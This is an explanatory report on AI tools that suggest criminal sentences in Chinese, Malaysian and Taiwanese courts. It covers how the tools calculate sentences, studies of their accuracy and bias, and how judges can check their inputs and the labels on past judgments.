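# How judges supervise AI tools that suggest sentences

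## What sentencing suggestion tools are and who uses them

Sentencing suggestion tools are computer programs that help criminal courts decide how severely to punish someone found guilty. The software takes in the facts of a case and returns a sentence, a range of sentences, or an alert that the judge's intended sentence is out of line with earlier ones. Courts in Malaysia and China use such tools today. Taiwan's judiciary launched a sentencing information system in 2023 and also built a program for drafting judgments, which it later suspended. Officials in all three places describe the software as an aid and insist that the judge decides.

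A *sentencing suggestion* is a sentence or range of sentences that software proposes to a judge for one case. Readers need to know how a judge decides a sentence without the software to understand what the suggestion adds or replaces.

### From guilt to sentence

A conviction or guilty plea establishes which offence the defendant committed, and the legislature has usually set a range of punishments for that offence. The range can be very wide. Under China's Criminal Law, for example, rape carries three to ten years in prison, or from ten years in prison to death if there are aggravating circumstances. A judge cannot determine a particular defendant's sentence from such a wide range alone.

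Many legal systems therefore add sentencing guidelines. China's are relevant here because they work in numbers and much Chinese sentencing software builds on them. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued national guidelines for fifteen common offences in 2013, added eight more offences in 2017, and revised the text in 2021 together with the country's top prosecuting body. Provinces supplement them with more detailed rules. Under the guidelines, a judge begins with a *baseline sentence*, the term that the offence and its harm call for before any adjustment. The judge then adjusts it for *sentencing factors*, which are facts that the law or practice treats as raising or lowering a sentence. Aggravating factors, such as a previous conviction, raise it, and mitigating factors, such as compensation paid to the victim, lower it.

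Under the Chinese guidelines, a confession can take up to 20% off a prison term. The judge decides how large the reduction should be, whether the defendant confessed at once and led the police to the stolen goods or confessed on the morning of the trial, when the evidence was overwhelming. The judge then decides whether the total looks right for that defendant, whether to choose prison, a fine or probation, and what reasons to give. This freedom to choose within the legal limits is called judicial discretion. An appeal court may later revise the result.

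Judges have discretion in sentencing because cases differ, but this also allows similar cases to receive different sentences. Large disparities between judges and regions have long troubled Chinese courts, and reformers there adopted the slogan "same case, same sentence", partly to make arbitrary or corrupt sentencing harder. Greater consistency is the main promise of sentencing tools, but a consistent sentence can still be wrong for the individual. Zhao Chunhua ran a stall in a park where visitors shot at balloons with toy guns to win prizes. A court convicted her of illegal possession of guns and sentenced her to three and a half years in prison. The sentence followed from the rules, but critics thought it plainly out of proportion to a harmless business. Software that had learned those rules perfectly would presumably have suggested something similar.

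### Four kinds of tool

The most limited tools only find past cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, describes a system at the Supreme People's Court that automatically identifies relevant past decisions and shows them to the judge. Such a tool does not directly suggest a sentence, because the judge still has to decide whether the cases are really alike and what follows if they are. But the selection of cases can still hint at a sentence, for example if it includes ten severe sentences and no lenient ones.

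Other tools also propose a sentence. In a simple version, the judge ticks the relevant factors and the software displays the average sentence in past "similar" cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice gives the example of drunk driving, where the factors include the blood alcohol level and the amount of damage. Little Judge Bao, a commercial program named after a famously upright Song dynasty official, has the user select the offence, the circumstances and the aggravating and mitigating factors from lists. It then recommends a range of terms that may span only a month. The Malaysian system also gives the magistrate a recommended range.

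A third group of tools checks the sentence a judge already has in mind and issues a *deviation warning* if it differs markedly from those in similar past judgments. The High People's Court of Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast, has a platform that captures the case file automatically, predicts a sentence, and calculates a ratio from the gap between the prediction and the judge's actual sentence. When the ratio passes a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning. The software must calculate an expected sentence before it can measure the gap, so a warning, like a proposal, contains a sentencing suggestion, whether or not the judge ever sees the figure.

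Language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text, can also suggest a sentence to the judge as part of a complete draft judgment. The Judicial Yuan, which runs Taiwan's courts, commissioned Chunghwa Telecom to build such a system. *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, a note published by the law firm Winkler Partners on 1 November 2023, describes the intended procedure. The judge specifies details such as whether the defendant is guilty, whether the defendant confessed or denied the charge, which articles of law apply, and whether the facts of the crime come from the indictment. The system then drafts the full judgment, with the operative part, the facts, the reasoning and the sentence, and the judge may adopt or rewrite it. The developers trained the model on judgments from 1996 to 2021.

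In Taiwan, the aim was more to save time than to make sentences consistent. The Taipei Times (2023) quoted a court source in August as saying that a criminal judge's monthly load had risen from 56.1 cases in 2013 to 59.67 in 2022, and that a quarter of those cases concerned drunk driving. Automatic drafting seems well suited to routine cases. Unlike a bare number, a draft judgment includes reasons, which the software wrote to go with the sentence. A judge who changes the sentence also has to rewrite the reasoning, so it is easier to accept the sentence and sign the draft.

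The Judicial Yuan planned a trial of the system for September 2023, covering drunk driving and assisting fraud. The Taipei Times (2023) reported in late September that groups including the Taiwan Bar Association and the Judicial Reform Foundation wanted the Judicial Yuan to explain first how it would prevent erroneous and biased judgments. Some legislators feared the system would become a machine for producing guilty verdicts. The Judicial Yuan answered that judges would still find the facts and make the final decision. It also postponed the trial to November and limited it to drunk-driving cases in two district courts, Shilin and Tainan. No court had used the system on a real case when Winkler Partners wrote, and it is not clear that either court ever did. *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents* (Liu, 2026) records that the Judicial Yuan has since suspended the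 system. Liu would go further and bar generative AI from fact-finding and the application of law in judgments, while allowing it for routine enforcement paperwork.

The High People's Court of Hainan, an island province in southern China, uses a system that extracts the key facts of a case and helps write the judgment by drawing on earlier rulings. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that the system has cut the time needed to produce judgments by more than half and helps standardise sentencing and legal reasoning.

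These tools do more than report sentencing statistics. A database of statistics might show how many theft cases in the Beijing courts led to prison and how many to probation. The judge chooses the query and works out whether the results, which describe a group of cases, are relevant to the defendant. Sentencing suggestion tools do some or all of that work by selecting the cases that count as similar or by turning them into a figure for this defendant. The difference can be small. The average in the drunk-driving example above is a statistic, but it becomes a sentencing suggestion once the program presents it as the recommended sentence for the case at hand.

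### Where courts use them

Chinese courts began using sentencing software early. In 2006 the Zichuan District People's Court in Zibo, Shandong Province, introduced a program it had developed with a technology company. Courts have since adopted different tools, and some are better equipped than others. Shanghai's High People's Court built the 206 System with the speech and AI company iFlyTek. The system, now in its fourth version, checks evidence, identifies legal issues and recommends sentences to judges and prosecutors. Courts and prosecutors in several other provinces have adopted comparable iFlyTek systems. The Supreme People's Court introduced its similar-case system in 2018. A district prosecutor's office in Guangdong has used Little Judge Bao since 2022, and various courts now use it too. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice also lists a Xiao Baogong Intelligent Sentencing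 Prediction System as a separate tool, but the Chinese name translates as "Little Judge Bao", so the two entries may well describe the same product.

Prosecutors' use of these programs also matters for judges. Under Chinese procedure law, when a defendant has pleaded guilty and accepted punishment, the court must in principle adopt the prosecutor's recommended sentence. A prosecutor can therefore pass on a sentence suggested by software, and the judge may see it as an ordinary recommendation from the prosecutor.

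National policy favours more of this. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI in the judiciary that set a target of giving every court AI support by the end of 2025. They also forbid AI to make judicial decisions in place of the judge, however far the technology advances. The opinions are guidance, not enforceable law. The courts of Shenzhen launched an AI-assisted trial system on 28 June 2024, and it has since played a part in more than 600,000 cases, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report by the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经). China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) says the Shenzhen courts use AI in case filing, document review, hearings and the drafting of documents, so the 600,000 figure can't be used to count how many sentences software has suggested.

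Malaysia's tool is called both the Artificial Intelligence Sentencing System and the Artificial Intelligence in Court System. The judiciary developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems for the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026) dates its first use to February 2020, when a magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, applied it to cases under the Dangerous Drugs Act. In July 2021 the Chief Registrar of the Federal Court announced a phased introduction in the Sessions Courts and Magistrates' Courts of Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) described a gradual introduction there that was still under way four years later.

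In Malaysia, a judge or magistrate enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record into the system, along with the quantity of the drug in drug cases, and the system returns a recommended range. Malaysia has described the system to the United Nations as a "non-binding guideline for judges". A judge who imposes a different sentence makes a *departure*. In the first reported case, *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020), the software suggested ten months in prison for possession of 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, but the magistrate imposed twelve, partly to deter others. As of July 2026, Malaysia had no rules specifically for AI in criminal proceedings and did not require its judges to train in AI.

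Taiwan uses a sentencing information system, which the Judicial Yuan launched on 6 February 2023 to coincide with a reform under which lay citizens sit beside professional judges in serious criminal trials and help to decide the sentence. People who have never sentenced anyone need a point of comparison. More recent Taiwanese projects do not deal with sentencing. 蘇 (2026), in *正確使用AI 司法機關推模型指引規範*, reports that the Justice Ministry and the Judicial Yuan are promoting dedicated language models and guidelines for their use. 聯合新聞網's *檢察官AI助理年底試辦 省時三成* describes the ministry's AI assistant for prosecutors, which four offices are due to try out at the end of the year. It will index case files and help to word decisions not to prosecute, but the ministry forbids generating indictments automatically.

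Many other courts have AI tools that are not used in sentencing. South Korea's courts opened a pilot system in February 2026 that searches precedents, statutes and commentaries and shows its references, according to 고's *법원, 생성형 AI 기반 ‘재판지원 AI 시스템’ 시범 개통* (2026). About six civil judges in Los Angeles County are testing a program that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

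Ho (2025), in *Judges and Algorithms*, counts the United States with Malaysia and China among the countries that have put sentencing systems into practice, and American judges do consult software when they sentence. But the best-known American program, COMPAS, produces risk scores rather than sentencing suggestions, which propose a punishment. A *risk score* estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss court, and a judge uses it to inform a decision about that person.

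### What there is to verify

Suppose a tool suggests a sentence of ten months. The judge can examine how the tool produced that figure, if the court and the supplier allow it. But the judge cannot check the figure like a forecast, because nothing that happens later will prove that ten months was the right sentence.

The material most readily available to the judge is the *inputs*, all the case data that the tool received, whether a person typed it in or software read it from the file. Some inputs will carry *annotations*, labels stating that a passage or fact counts as a given sentencing factor and with what value. For example, an annotation may label "he told the officers everything" as a confession. The *past judgments* are less readily available. These are the decided cases from which the tool takes its comparisons or learns its *weights*, the amounts by which it lets each factor change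 the suggested sentence. A judge who wants to check all this before relying on the suggested sentence may have to do so after seeing it, when it may already have begun to influence the judgement that should be testing it, an effect that psychologists call *anchoring*.

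## How a tool calculates a suggested sentence

How well a judge can check a suggested sentence depends largely on how the tool calculates it. Some tools apply the sentencing guidelines step by step, as a clerk could on paper. Others use a formula with weights estimated from past judgments, compare the case with earlier ones, or give the facts to a language model that generates a number. Tools often combine these methods.

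### Guideline arithmetic

Little Judge Bao, the commercial Chinese program, is the easiest to follow because it shows its calculations. The user selects the offence and, because provinces have their own rules, the place of trial. The circumstances listed include the number of victims, how badly they were hurt and whether the defendant acted with particular cruelty. The aggravating and mitigating factors include the defendant's age, a disability, a confession, surrender to the police, compensation and earlier convictions. Some have sub-options, such as whether a guilty plea came during the investigation, at charging, at trial or on appeal.

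The program then produces a table. In one sample result, the law sets a range of three to ten years. The program starts from 66 to 69 months and adds 1 month for the large amount of money, which gives a baseline sentence of 67 to 70 months. The guidelines allow a reduction of up to 60% for mitigating factors such as a guilty plea, a confession and compensation, and the program applies the full 60%. The remaining 40% of the baseline is 26.8 to 28 months, so the program recommends 27 to 28 months.

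A judge can redo this calculation in a minute. The extra month for the money adds only about twelve days, because the reduction applies to it as well. The percentage matters much more. A reduction of 40% would give about 40 to 42 months, and one of 20% about 54 to 56. The guidelines permit all of these, so choosing 60% decides a question that they leave to the judge. The table shows the permitted range and the chosen percentage side by side, but not why this defendant should get the maximum reduction. The judge can change the percentage and see how the suggested sentence changes. The program also lets the user adjust the amount of discretion in the baseline.

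The final range is only one month wide because the program started with a three-month range and reduced both ends by 60%, which would narrow any range. This does not mean that courts usually sentence such defendants within a month of each other.

The recommended 27 to 28 months is also below the three-year minimum higher up in the same table. There may be a good legal basis for this, because some mitigating factors allow a Chinese court to go below the minimum. But the table doesn't show that basis, and the judge would have to find it before adopting the figure.

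The judge can see the statutory range, the starting range, the additions, the permitted reduction and the reduction applied, but not how the program narrowed wide legal ranges to 66–69 months and exactly 60%. Its developers used past judgments as well as national and local guidelines, and the narrowing presumably comes from those judgments.

### A formula with fitted weights

The guidelines set a maximum reduction for a confession, but they do not reveal how much courts usually give. Researchers can estimate this from past judgments. Jin, Zheng and Guo (2025), in *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability*, do so for the Chinese offence of intentionally injuring another person. They call their formula the Saturated Mechanistic Sentencing model, and it follows the same order as the guidelines:

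sentence = S [ (a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ + d·x₃ + e·x₄) × (1 + p₁z₁) × (1 + p₂z₂) × … × (1 + q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + … + η) + ε ]

The bracket that begins with *a* is the baseline sentence, where *a* is the starting point for the offence in months. The four *x* terms count victims in four groups: those with slight injuries, minor injuries and serious injuries, and those who died. The values *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* are how many months each victim in the corresponding group adds.

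The *z* terms are priority factors, which apply to the baseline first. Each *z* is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and *p* is its weight. If a factor with a weight of −0.3 is present, the bracket becomes 0.7 and reduces the sentence by 30%. If the factor is absent, the bracket is 1 and changes nothing. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (Dai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) develops the model further and lists thirteen priority factors. Most concern the offender's capacity or part in the crime, such as being under 18 or over 75, having diminished responsibility, using excessive force in self-defence, failing to complete the crime, or acting as an accessory.

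The *v* terms are the ordinary factors, such as surrender, compensation, the victim's forgiveness or a previous conviction, and each *q* is the weight of one of them. The program adds these weights before multiplying. The constant η stands for the combined influence of everything the formula leaves out, and ε for random variation. S keeps the result within the legal limits by raising any figure below the minimum to the minimum and lowering any figure above the maximum to the maximum.

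The suggested sentence depends on which factors the program multiplies and which it adds. Suppose the baseline is 60 months, with one priority factor of −30% and two ordinary factors of −20% and −10%. The priority factor reduces the sentence to 42 months, and the ordinary factors together take 30% off that, so the result is 60 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29.4 months. Adding all three percentages would take 60% off the baseline and give 24 months, which is over five months less. If a program wrongly treated the −20% factor as a priority factor too, the result would be 60 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 30.2 months.

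If the offence carries a minimum of 36 months, as serious injury does in the model, both 29.4 and 24 become 36. A judge who sees only the 36 cannot tell which calculation the program used, or whether it was the right one. The minimum can also hide a missing factor. If the program overlooked the −10% factor, the formula would give 33.6 months, and the judge would still see 36. A simple remedy is to print the figure from before the limits are applied. That figure is useful when the defendant has a factor that permits a sentence below the minimum, because the current formula would never suggest one.

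To find the weights, Jin and colleagues took 4,305 judgments from China Judgments Online, the courts' public database. They used software, which can misread a judgment, to extract 82 features from the text, most recorded simply as present or absent. The fitting program works through the cases in date order. It predicts the sentence in each case, compares the prediction with what the court imposed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the formula predicted 30 months and the court gave 36, the program raises the weights of the factors present in that case. Each adjustment also includes part of the previous one, which makes the weights change more smoothly.

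Jin and colleagues chose this method because its weights can change as sentencing rules and practice change. But the same facts may therefore produce a different suggestion next year. Anyone reconstructing a suggestion later, for instance on appeal, would need the weights the tool used at the time.

Dai and colleagues stress that judges can interpret the formula, unlike a typical machine-learning program. This is true of the formula printed above, but less true of the version they fit. To make the fitting manageable, they multiply out the brackets and give each combination of priority factors its own coefficient. A young accessory, for example, brings in one coefficient for being young, another for being an accessory and a third for being both. In the printed formula, the coefficient for being both must equal the product of the separate weights. The fitting procedure doesn't enforce this,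 so the predictions may not match the printed formula exactly. With 13 priority factors and 22 ordinary ones, they count 565,248 coefficients in the expanded version. They recover the individual weights from these coefficients and then continue fitting with the short formula, which at least leaves a set of numbers that a person could read.

#### How accurate the formula is

Jin and colleagues measure accuracy as one minus the average relative error. If a court imposed 10 months and the formula predicted 12, the error is 20% and the case scores 80%. A prediction of 120 months for a 100-month sentence also scores 80%, even though 20 extra months in prison are much worse than 2.

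They also calculated the best score the formula could achieve with the true weights, which is 83.61% for minor injury and 95.13% for serious injury. The score can't reach 100% because real sentences differ even when all the recorded factors are the same. The standard deviation of these differences is about 3.4 months for minor injury and 9.2 months for serious injury. The best score is higher for serious injury, even though those sentences vary more, because they are longer and an error of one month lowers the score less. The 36-month minimum probably helps too, since the formula is exactly right whenever its result falls below the minimum and the court imposed the minimum.

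In the paper's tests, the model outperformed six standard methods, by 3.98% for serious injury and 1.3% for minor injury, and came close to the ceilings. The "guaranteed accuracy" in the title is a mathematical lower bound on the long-run average. It depends on the random variation, how fast the true weights change, the shortest sentence the law allows, and a constant whose value the paper does not give. The bound therefore does not provide a definite percentage, and it does not apply to any single case.

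A judge would be wrong to read the ceiling as the limit of good sentencing. The calculation counts every difference that the recorded factors cannot explain as noise. Some of these differences surely are noise, such as arbitrary differences between judges, but others may arise because a judge noticed something important about a defendant that was not among the 82 features. A well-justified departure lowers the accuracy score just as a careless sentence does.

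Dai and colleagues try to account for some of these unrecorded influences by replacing the constant η with the output of a neural network, a program that learns patterns by adjusting many connected numbers. The network uses facts that the law does not list as sentencing factors to produce a separate correction for each case. In the example above, a correction of +0.1 would raise the sentence from 29.4 to 33.6 months, and a correction of −0.1 would lower it to 25.2. During training, a penalty keeps the average correction close to the constant from the simpler model, but an individual defendant could still receive a large correction.

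Dai and colleagues used 87,588 judgments on minor injury and 9,228 on serious injury, from 2019 to 2024. The hybrid model scored 86.66% for minor injury and 95.25% for serious injury. The formula without the network scored 80.69% and 90.59%, while a neural network without the formula scored 85.66% and 94.38%. The network thus accounts for most of the gain, but it is the part a judge can least inspect. A tool could display the size of the correction, but not a legal reason for it. Dai and colleagues also do not list the facts that go into the network.

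Both of the hybrid's scores are higher than the ceilings that Jin and colleagues calculated, but the scores and ceilings are not directly comparable, because Dai and colleagues use different data and a more lenient measure. They ignore any error of up to 20% of the real sentence or two months, whichever is larger. A prediction of 8 months counts as perfectly accurate if the court imposed 6, and so does a prediction of 118 months if the court imposed 100. They took the 20% from the sentencing guidelines and the two months from interviews with judges, as a fair allowance for discretion. The measure is reasonable for checking whether a suggestion falls within the normal range of disagreement between judges, but it is a poor guide to how many months the suggestion is likely to be off.

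There are two other reasons for caution. When training started from random values, Dai and colleagues ran it ten times and chose the best result, so an ordinary run would probably do somewhat worse. Their ordinary factors also include "probation", which they do not define. This is a normal sentencing factor if it means the defendant was on probation at the time of the offence. But if it means the court suspended the sentence, the model was given part of the judge's decision and predicted the rest.

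Neither paper reports that a court uses its model. A court that did could show the judge the starting point, the months added for each victim, the weight of each factor and the subtotal before the legal limits. This would give the judge more to check than any other method of calculating a sentence from past judgments.

### Comparison with past cases

A tool can also skip the guideline steps and base its suggestion on the sentences courts gave in similar cases. The result depends on which cases count as similar and how the tool combines their sentences. For example, ten similar cases might have sentences of 6, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 24 months. The average is 11.2 months, or 9.8 if the software leaves out the 24-month case as too unusual. The full range is 6 to 24 months, but the middle half of the cases runs only from 8 to 12. A judge who receives a range of 8 to 12 months might reasonably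 assume that nobody got two years, unless the tool also displays the cases.

Malaysia's system bases its recommended range on sentencing patterns in comparable cases from the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The developers built the algorithm on information in those courts' electronic case management system. When the system came to Peninsular Malaysia, the comparisons still came from the Borneo courts.

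The Institute gives no formula, weights or accuracy figure for the system. It also doesn't explain what makes two cases comparable, how many cases a range is based on, or how the algorithm sets the ends of the range. The ten months suggested in *Denis v Public Prosecutor* might be the average of a few cases or an estimate from thousands. The magistrate would need to know which, because adding a sixth case to an average of five can shift it by months.

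On this description, the judge can see the inputs and the range, but not how the tool gets from one to the other. Occupation, nationality and marital status might have a large effect on the range, a small one or none. A magistrate could learn a little by entering the same case twice with only the occupation changed, if the system allows trial entries. A change in the range would prove that occupation counts, but an unchanged range would not rule it out, since occupation might still matter for another offence or in combination with a different criminal record.

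Shanghai's 206 System uses many more facts. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin describe its similar-case function, which they studied with data from the city's prosecutors. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, and the system finds similar cases and recommends an outcome. It considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. The developers trained it on past verdicts using deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Wu and Lin give an example prediction of three to five years in prison, a far wider range than Little Judge Bao's single month. The wider range may reflect the uncertainty better, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure for either tool.

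Wu and Lin mention only a few of the variables, and they give neither weights nor a rule for measuring similarity. The companies behind the system treat its algorithms as trade secrets. Wu and Lin also give no figure for how closely its predictions match the sentences that courts would otherwise impose. They report how often judges accepted recommendations that prosecutors made with the system's help, but this does not measure accuracy, because the recommendation may have influenced the sentence.

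Publishing the algorithm would not solve the whole problem. In the formula for intentional injury, forgiveness has a single weight that a judge can look up and dispute, but a deep neural network has no such number. The effect of forgiveness is spread over all the network's connections and may depend on the suspect's job, the type of offence and dozens of other variables. The developers could calculate how much the prediction changes if forgiveness is removed in a particular case, which would be worth showing to the judge, but this would not explain why the change is, say, three months rather than six.

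The similar cases are easier to examine, because a judge can read them and decide whether they resemble the case at hand. But they may not explain the suggested sentence. Software can predict a sentence with a neural network and separately retrieve similar cases to display beside it. The judge might then find fault with every case displayed, but those faults would have no bearing on the calculation. A tool that works by comparison should make clear whether it calculated the suggested sentence from the cases it displays.

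### Asking a language model

A user can describe the case to a language model and ask for a sentence. The model generates its answer piece by piece, choosing words and numbers that are likely to come next. It can arrive at "eighteen months" without setting a baseline or applying percentages.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested whether such answers change for reasons that ought not to matter. They started with 1,100 Chinese judgments and chose 65 characteristics of the case or the people involved that should normally have no effect on the sentence. These include the defendant's sex, ethnicity and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers replaced the passage that stated the characteristic with an alternative and kept the rest of the case the same. They also added characteristics that judgments rarely mention, such as sexual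 orientation. This produced 177,100 versions of case facts. For some characteristics, they excluded offences where the law might treat the fact as relevant. A defendant's occupation, for example, can matter in a bribery case.

The researchers tested 16 language models and put each version in a separate query so that a model could not compare versions. In the main tests, they set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero.

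The paper defines inconsistency as the proportion of judgments in which the model's output changes when a characteristic changes. If replacing "male" with "female" altered the sentence in 150 out of 1,000 judgments, the inconsistency for sex would be 15%. The overall figure is an average across all the characteristics, with more weight given to those with more usable cases. For the 15 models run at temperature zero, the paper gives the average as over 15% in one sentence and around 18% in the next.

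This measure counts every change equally, whether the sentence moves by a month or by five years, and ignores the direction. It also does not isolate the effect of the characteristic. Some of the changes may be random, because language models can answer the same question differently even at temperature zero. Random variation is hardly better for the defendant than variation with the judge's age, but the two would need different remedies.

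Hu and colleagues therefore tested separately for bias, meaning a consistent shift in one direction. They compared versions of the same judgment so that differences between cases could not distort the result. They made 96 comparisons for each model at a 10% significance threshold, so about 10 would look significant by chance. Of the 15 models, 14 had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. When sex had an effect, women generally received lighter sentences. When rural household registration had an effect, it tended to make sentences heavier. Earlier researchers had found both patterns in the decisions of human courts.

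The suggested sentences also differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, and the average percentage error was 219%. By the measure that Jin and colleagues use, that would be an accuracy of roughly minus 119%. An underestimate can never be wrong by more than 100%, so much of the error must come from sentences that were several times too long. The comparison favours the formula in one respect, because Jin and colleagues fitted it to a single offence, while the language models suggested sentences for many offences without special training. Most of the language models were also small or medium-sized and did not work through a problem at length before answering, so the size of the error is weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would perform.

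The models with more accurate predictions also showed more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to imitate real sentences also learns the inequalities in them. If so, a court that chose a tool only for its accuracy could end up with a more biased one.

Two tests from 2026 used other irrelevant facts. One is *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a small study by a single author at an American high school. Liu gave five chatbots a case of embezzlement from patients, with a doctor as the thief in one version and a receptionist in the other, and averaged the answers to each version, aiming for ten valid ones. In comparable experiments, people gave the defendant with the more prestigious job about eight months more. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more (3.14 years against 2.08). Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two versions of ChatGPT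 5 showed only small differences, not all in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4 produced no valid sentence in up to thirty attempts.

The doctor's job is arguably relevant, since stealing from one's own patients may be a worse breach of trust. The differences between the chatbots are harder to justify. For the same receptionist, the average sentence ranged from 2.08 years with DeepSeek to 3.94 years with Gemini, a gap of about 22 months. Switching chatbots changed the sentence more than changing the occupation did in any one chatbot. Liu also found wide variation between runs of the same model on other questions. When asked to rate the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10, models gave ratings from 3 to 9.

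In October, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns scores and probabilities instead of text. The researchers repeated a well-known anchoring experiment in which legal professionals threw dice before choosing a sentence, and gave longer sentences after a higher throw. They told Jev that someone had thrown two dice, gave the total, and then presented the same shoplifting case each time. Jev then spread its probabilities over a scale of sentences from 3 to 9 months. The researchers collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12.

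The dice affected Jev's sentences, but much less than they had affected the professionals'. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9, a difference of about nine days. The professionals' average had risen from 5.28 to 7.81 months. Jev's sentences fell slightly between totals of 2 and 4, then rose from 5 onwards. Still, a judge could hardly defend adding even a few days in prison because of a dice roll.

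Jev also outputs a confidence score, which is lower when the probabilities are more widely spread. The average confidence was never above 17.6%, and for a total of 12 it was 0.8%. The average sentence of 6.81 months for that total therefore came from probabilities that were spread almost evenly. A bare suggestion of "about seven months" would hide this useful information. However, the probabilities are not a legal calculation, because they contain no baseline and no amount for any sentencing factor.

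An ordinary chatbot can write out a baseline and a list of deductions if the user asks for them. The judge can then check the arithmetic and whether the law supports each deduction. But the written calculation is part of the generated answer, and the suggested sentence may depend on factors the calculation leaves out. A model that gives poorer defendants longer sentences could still produce an explanation that mentions only the injury and the confession. To detect this, the court would have to run the case several times with the defendant's wealth changed and several times without any change, since a single different answer might be random. A judge with a full caseload is unlikely to do that for each defendant, so the testing would have to happen before the court adopts the tool and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

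A less risky approach is to use a language model to help extract the facts from judgments and a formula to calculate the sentence, as Jin and colleagues did. Such a tool could show the judge each sentencing factor beside the passage the model took it from, and the judge could correct the factor before the program calculated the sentence.

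## How facts are labelled as sentencing factors, and how a judge can check the labels

A tool that works from sentencing factors relies on annotations of both the case being sentenced and past judgments. The annotations on the current case determine which increases and reductions the tool applies to the defendant. Those on past judgments determine how large the increases and reductions are, or which cases the tool treats as similar. If the software misses a confession in the case file, the error harms only that defendant, and a judge who has read the file can notice it. Missed confessions in past judgments may distort every later suggestion, and the judge usually cannot see the cause.

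Suppose that courts have decided 100 similar cases. The 60 defendants who confessed got 40 months each and the 40 who did not got 50, so a confession reduced the sentence by 20%. Now suppose that the software wrongly labels 20 of the confession cases "no confession". The cases with that label then consist of 40 sentences of 50 months and 20 of 40 months, which average 46.7 months. A confession now seems to reduce the sentence by only 14%. A tool that took 14% off a baseline of 50 months would suggest about 43 months for the next defendant who confessed, although the courts had been giving 40.

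### Labels on the case being sentenced

People make some of these annotations by hand. The user of Little Judge Bao ticks a confession in a list, and the Malaysian magistrate types in the quantity of the drug. Whoever ticks the box has to decide whether the defendant's statement amounts to a confession. That person can be wrong, but the judge at least knows who decided and can look at the list.

Software can also read the case file, as on the Jiangsu platform. This saves typing, but a judge who sees only the prediction or a warning has no list of factors to correct.

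Lee (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law*, proposes a tool for South Korean prosecutors, who can request fines for drunk driving and other traffic offences without a full trial. A language model reads the police reports, the breath-test results and the record of the suspect's interrogation, and lists the sentencing factors it finds. It must give a "reference text" for each factor, which is the passage that supports it. In Lee's example, the factor is a high risk to public traffic safety, and the reference text is an incident report that the car crashed into the median barrier. The screen shows the factors on one side and the original document on the other, with the passage highlighted.

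Every factor starts out unconfirmed, and the program leaves it out of the calculation until a person confirms it. A separate program then applies the sentencing guidelines by fixed rules, so the language model does no arithmetic. If the prosecutor confirms two factors that exclude each other, the calculation stops and both go back to the prosecutor.

Lee works for a company, SLING AI, and presents all this as a proposal, so we don't know whether busy prosecutors would read the passages or simply click through them. The default protects the defendant from aggravating factors that nobody has checked, but it also drops unchecked mitigating factors, which may raise the fine. If the model misses a factor altogether, there is no entry to confirm and no highlighted passage to draw attention to it.

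### Labels on past judgments

*LEEC* (Xue, Kong and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 15,831 Chinese criminal judgments, labelled by law students, for training and testing such software. The 159 labels cover the defendant, the victim, the case and the crime. Law professors trained the students, who worked from a 155-page guideline with definitions, possible values and examples. In 4,182 judgments, the students recorded each label's value and marked the passage and key words that supported it. In the other 11,600 or so, they recorded only the value, so anyone who doubts a label has to search the judgment for the passage.

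Labelling by hand is slow, so Jin and colleagues used software to label the injury cases behind their formula. They used pattern matching for phrases that courts always write the same way, such as case numbers and standard clauses, and a language model for the rest.

Taiwan's Judicial Yuan was working on sentencing factors before it launched its current system in 2023. *Exploiting Machine Learning Models for Chinese Legal Documents Labeling* (Lin, Kuo and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Judicial Yuan introduced a sentencing information system in 2011. That version covered sexual offences and gave statistics on the sentences and on the reasons for raising or lowering them.

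A later project extended the idea to drunk driving. PDIS's *Answering “why only a light penalty?” for drink-driving*, an undated page from a Taiwanese government office for digital innovation, describes how a Judicial Yuan team of legal and data experts developed it for the Presidential Hackathon, a public competition. The team collected about 50,000 drink-driving judgments, used machine learning to sort the factors in them, and set up those factors in the sentencing information system. A user enters facts such as breath alcohol content and vehicle type. The system returns a range of penalties along with judgments in similar cases, and the user can change one factor to see how the outcome differs.

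The team wanted to help members of the public understand sentences that seemed too light, but a judge could use the same range as a sentencing suggestion. PDIS does not report an error rate or whether people checked the software's sorting. Even if the software recorded the vehicle type correctly in 95% of the judgments, about 2,500 of the 50,000 would have the wrong type. A user who reads the similar judgments could notice an error there, but not in the judgments that the system used only to calculate the range.

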